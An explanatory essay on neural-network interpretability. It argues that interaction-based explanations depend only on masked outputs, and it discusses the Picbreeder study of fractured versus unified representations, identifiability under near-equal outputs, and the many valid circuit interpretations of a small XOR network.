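### The argument from identical outputs

The effect of a set of patches is a sum of masked outputs, some added and some subtracted. Nothing else about the network enters the formula. Suppose that two networks, f and g, satisfy

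v_f(T) = v_g(T) for every masked state T

Then I_f(S) = I_g(S) for every set S, whatever the weights and activations of f and g. The AND-OR version has the same property, because the optimiser that splits the outputs between ANDs and ORs also uses only the outputs. Conversely, by universal matching, the effects and the fully masked output together determine every masked output, so the interactions and the masked outputs contain the same information.

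Two tiny networks show how much this leaves open. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 when a patch is visible and 0 when it is masked:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

g = x₁ + x₂ − 1 + ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The networks f and g both output 1 when both patches are visible and 0 otherwise, so each has a single AND interaction with an effect of 1. But the ReLU unit in f is active only when both patches are visible, while the one in g is active only when both are masked. Deleting the ReLU unit therefore changes the output with both patches visible from 1 to 0 in f, but leaves it at 1 in g.

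The argument applies only to networks that agree on masked inputs, which is a stricter condition than agreeing on ordinary photographs. Interactions can therefore distinguish two classifiers that label every test photograph identically if the classifiers respond differently to masking, but not otherwise.

### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares real networks of this kind. Each network draws one picture, pixel by pixel. It takes a pixel's horizontal position x, vertical position y and distance d from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Researchers can colour each pixel by the activation of one hidden neuron to get a complete map of what that neuron does.

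The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next generation by changing the networks' weights and occasionally adding neurons or connections. There was no target picture, and visitors could continue from pictures that others had published.

Kumar and colleagues took three of the resulting pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) and rewrote the evolved network behind each as an ordinary layered network, without changing what it computes. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reproduce the picture. The trained networks' pictures look the same as the originals.

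The hidden layers look different. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. The network uses only 24 distinct activation maps, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output layer, and many maps contain fine patterns that look nothing like a skull. The trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately.

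The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In the evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained skull network, changing a weight distorted the picture and almost always broke its symmetry. In the trained apple network, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

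Kumar and colleagues call the trained networks' organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because the network stores one regularity, such as the shape of a wing, in several disconnected pieces. It is entangled because parts that should be independent affect one another. Kumar and colleagues regard the evolved networks as close to the opposite, which they call a "unified factored representation".

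Interactions would miss this difference. Suppose an analyst treats x and y as the two input variables, masks them by setting them to 0 and recalculates d each time. The joint effect on a pixel's brightness is then

v(x, y) − v(x, 0) − v(0, y) + v(0, 0)

These are the brightnesses of four pixels in the finished picture. If the two networks' pictures match, the interactions at every pixel also match, even though only one network builds both wings from shared parts.

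Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained networks are orderly too, but along directions that mix several neurons. When they redrew the maps along each layer's principal components, the directions in which its activations vary most, they found only slightly more order. The contrast also remained when they varied the weights in random directions. These checks make hidden order less likely, but they cannot cover every way of reorganising the activations. Networks with only ReLU units were also disorderly.

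### Objections and follow-up work

The experiment shows that very different internals can produce the same outputs, since one example is enough to prove this. The broader hypothesis that gradient descent tends to produce fractured representations even in large models has much weaker support.

One reason is scale, because a network that draws a single skull gains nothing in training from storing the symmetry once, whereas a network that had to draw thousands of skulls might. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it to future work. Their evidence about large models comes partly from other researchers' studies of internals, including one which found that language models often do arithmetic with many narrow rules instead of one general method. The rest comes from behaviour. For example, GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese.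 GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. As they point out, GPT-4 could have acquired one general procedure, or it could have separate procedures that now cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its correct answers.

The choice of pictures also favours the evolved networks. Each target was a picture already generated by a compact network, using sine and bell-shaped units that suit symmetrical patterns. An ordinary photograph may have no comparably neat solution. People also chose which pictures to breed over many generations, which may have favoured networks in which small changes produce attractive variants, and the single-weight test measures much the same property. The researchers judged order by eye and selected the examples they displayed, although they published every test.

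It is unclear which part of the evolutionary process made the evolved networks orderly. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Woolley and Stanley in which the same kind of evolution was given a Picbreeder image as a fixed target and produced much larger networks than the originals. This suggests that the absence of a target matters more than evolution itself. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of the visitors, but it was designed to recreate the conditions of the original experiment, not the quality of the networks' representations.

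Two other studies from 2026 suggest that gradient descent can do better. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, replaced judgement by eye with a score. They perturbed each nonzero weight in turn and used a vision-language model to check whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. The score is the percentage of weights for which it did. Evolved networks scored 57 to 86 per cent. Trained networks reached 18 to 28 per cent at best, after the researchers had repeatedly removed neurons whose maps nearly duplicated others in the same layer. Three standard methods of removing weights scored zero. Results were best at one depth, which differed from picture to picture. A weight that hardly affects the picture also counts towards the score, so the score partly measures robustness rather than order.

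In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network to compress the main network's activations, and penalised the main network when the compression failed. In successful runs, the butterfly network's maps became more symmetrical, but the result varied with the random starting weights. The increase in symmetry is not very surprising, because the penalty directly rewards regular activations.

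Their other experiment, on delayed generalisation in division modulo 97, shows more clearly why internals matter. With the penalty, the median time for a small transformer to generalise fell from 98,000 steps to 8,000 in the best setting that also used weight decay. In one setting without weight decay, however, only one of eight runs generalised in the time allowed. A penalty on a network's internals can therefore change how soon it learns a general rule, even when it already answers the training examples correctly. Sheppard and colleagues did not show that the more symmetrical butterfly networks also generalise sooner.

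### When outputs are nearly equal

If two language models have exactly the same outputs, identifiability theorems show that their last-layer representations are, under certain conditions, the same up to a linear map. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee similar representations when closeness is measured in the usual way.

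The usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averages the difference between two models' log probabilities, weighting each answer by the probability the first model gives it. Unlikely answers therefore count for very little. Suppose one model, shown a dog, gives "cat" a probability of 1 in 10,000 and "truck" 1 in 100 million, and another model swaps these two values. The KL divergence is only about 0.0009, yet the log odds of "cat" against "truck" go from 9.2 to −9.2.

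The proof uses this gap. In the first model, the inputs in each class form a cluster near that class's vector. The second model rearranges the class vectors and their clusters together, so that different classes become neighbours. For some rearrangements, no linear map can turn one layout into the other. Lengthening the class vectors makes both models more confident in the same answers. In the researchers' simulation, increasing this length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. A measure of linear similarity, which is 1 when a linear map relates the representations perfectly, never rose above 0.001.

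This weakens identifiability theorems that assume the lowest possible loss, such as the one by Reizinger and colleagues, because a model can come arbitrarily close to that loss without having the representation the theorem predicts. It also affects interactions. In the dog example, the log odds of "dog" are the same in both models, so an analyst who explained only that score could miss a difference visible in the scores for "cat" and "truck".

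The evidence from trained networks is weaker. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on the ten categories of CIFAR-10. In one model's representations, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another's, between cars and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, but the KL divergence between their outputs was about 1.1, so the outputs were not nearly equal. The last layer also had only two dimensions, which forces ten clusters into a ring where their order can easily vary. A layer with hundreds of dimensions has more room to arrange them. In a separate experiment on artificial data, wider networks had more similar outputs and more similar representations.

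Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance that gives significant weight to unlikely answers, and prove that models close by this measure must have similar representations. The CIFAR-10 models were too far apart for this guarantee to apply. All these results concern the last layer, and there is no comparable theory for earlier layers.

### Many explanations of one small network

Looking inside a network does not always remove the ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every subset of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output.

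Eighty-five circuits within the network still computed XOR when the rest of the network was removed. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR, or about 45,500 interpretations in total.

The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms that compute XOR from different gates and searching for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test a match, they changed an intermediate result in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 matches with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

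As the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

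These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement, since many of the circuits may differ by only a neuron or two. The circuit test is also lenient, because it accepts parts that could compute XOR by themselves even if the full network doesn't use them to compute it. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also justify leaving out the remaining components, which would probably rule out some candidates. But a test meant to identify a network's algorithm has a serious problem when a single network perfectly matches two different algorithms.

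The result creates a difficulty for theories about directions and circuits, because they rely on interventions to show that a proposed structure is real. The difficulty is greatest when researchers search through many possible structures and keep whichever one passes the intervention test. It is smaller when they predict the effect in advance, as Gurnee and colleagues did before inserting "@@" into ordinary prose to disrupt a model's line breaks.

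Interactions avoid this particular ambiguity because the outputs completely determine how to write XOR with ANDs. For the same reason, that description cannot be used to choose among the 85 circuits.

### The reply from interaction theorists

Quanshi Zhang's group replies that interactions belong to the whole network rather than to particular neurons. Zhang and colleagues add in their 2026 paper that interactions transfer between inputs and between models in a way that individual neurons do not. They suggest that interactions may therefore be a more fundamental part of what a network represents.

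The first point is reasonable, since a property can belong to a whole system without belonging to any of its parts, and many questions about a classifier concern only its behaviour. But anyone who makes this point concedes the argument from identical outputs, because if an interaction belongs to the function the whole network computes, every network that computes the same function has it, including both butterfly networks.

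The comparison with neurons is less convincing. Interactions recur across models more often than chance predicts, but this shows only that the models respond to masking in similar ways, not that their internals are similar. Single neurons are also a weak baseline, since two networks could represent the same features along different directions. A fairer comparison would first align the two networks' activations, for example with a linear map, and then measure how much they share.

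In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing older methods, that a simple substitute model can match a network's outputs without using the same inference patterns. They argue that interactions are more trustworthy because, as well as matching the outputs, they are few, recur across inputs and consistently favour the same category. Meeting all these conditions is much harder than matching the outputs alone. But researchers calculate all these properties from outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on all the masked inputs involved will either both meet the conditions or both fail to.

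The interaction formula can also take internal quantities as its variables, as in the group's 2025 study of directions in an inner layer. The results then depend on the network's internals, but also on the choice of layer and directions, so they are ambiguous in some of the same ways as circuits.

### Questions that outputs can and cannot answer

A question about a network cannot be answered from its interactions alone if the answer could differ between two networks with the same masked outputs.

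| Question about a dog classifier | Same answer for both networks? |
|---|---|
| Which patches raise the score only when they are visible together? | Yes |
| How does the score change when the ear is masked? | Yes |
| Which neurons or weights carry the eye-and-muzzle pattern? | Not necessarily |
| What else will change if someone edits one weight? | Not necessarily |
| How quickly will the network learn a new breed? | Not necessarily |

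The first two questions matter in practice. If a classifier's "dog" score depends on an interaction between the muzzle and a patch of grass, it is useful to know about that fault wherever the network stores the interaction.

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes fractured representations as a case where two networks can be equivalent under observation but disagree under an intervention, such as an edit. Suppose a developer wants to correct a language model that gives an outdated name for a company's chief executive. If the model stores the fact once, a single edit could correct every answer that depends on it. If the model stores it in several pieces, the same edit might correct the answer to one wording of the question but leave the old name in answers to other wordings. Both models could have given identical answers before the edit. An analyst could extract interactions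 before and after the edit to see which answers changed and which words now influence them, but could not have predicted the difference from the interactions extracted before it.
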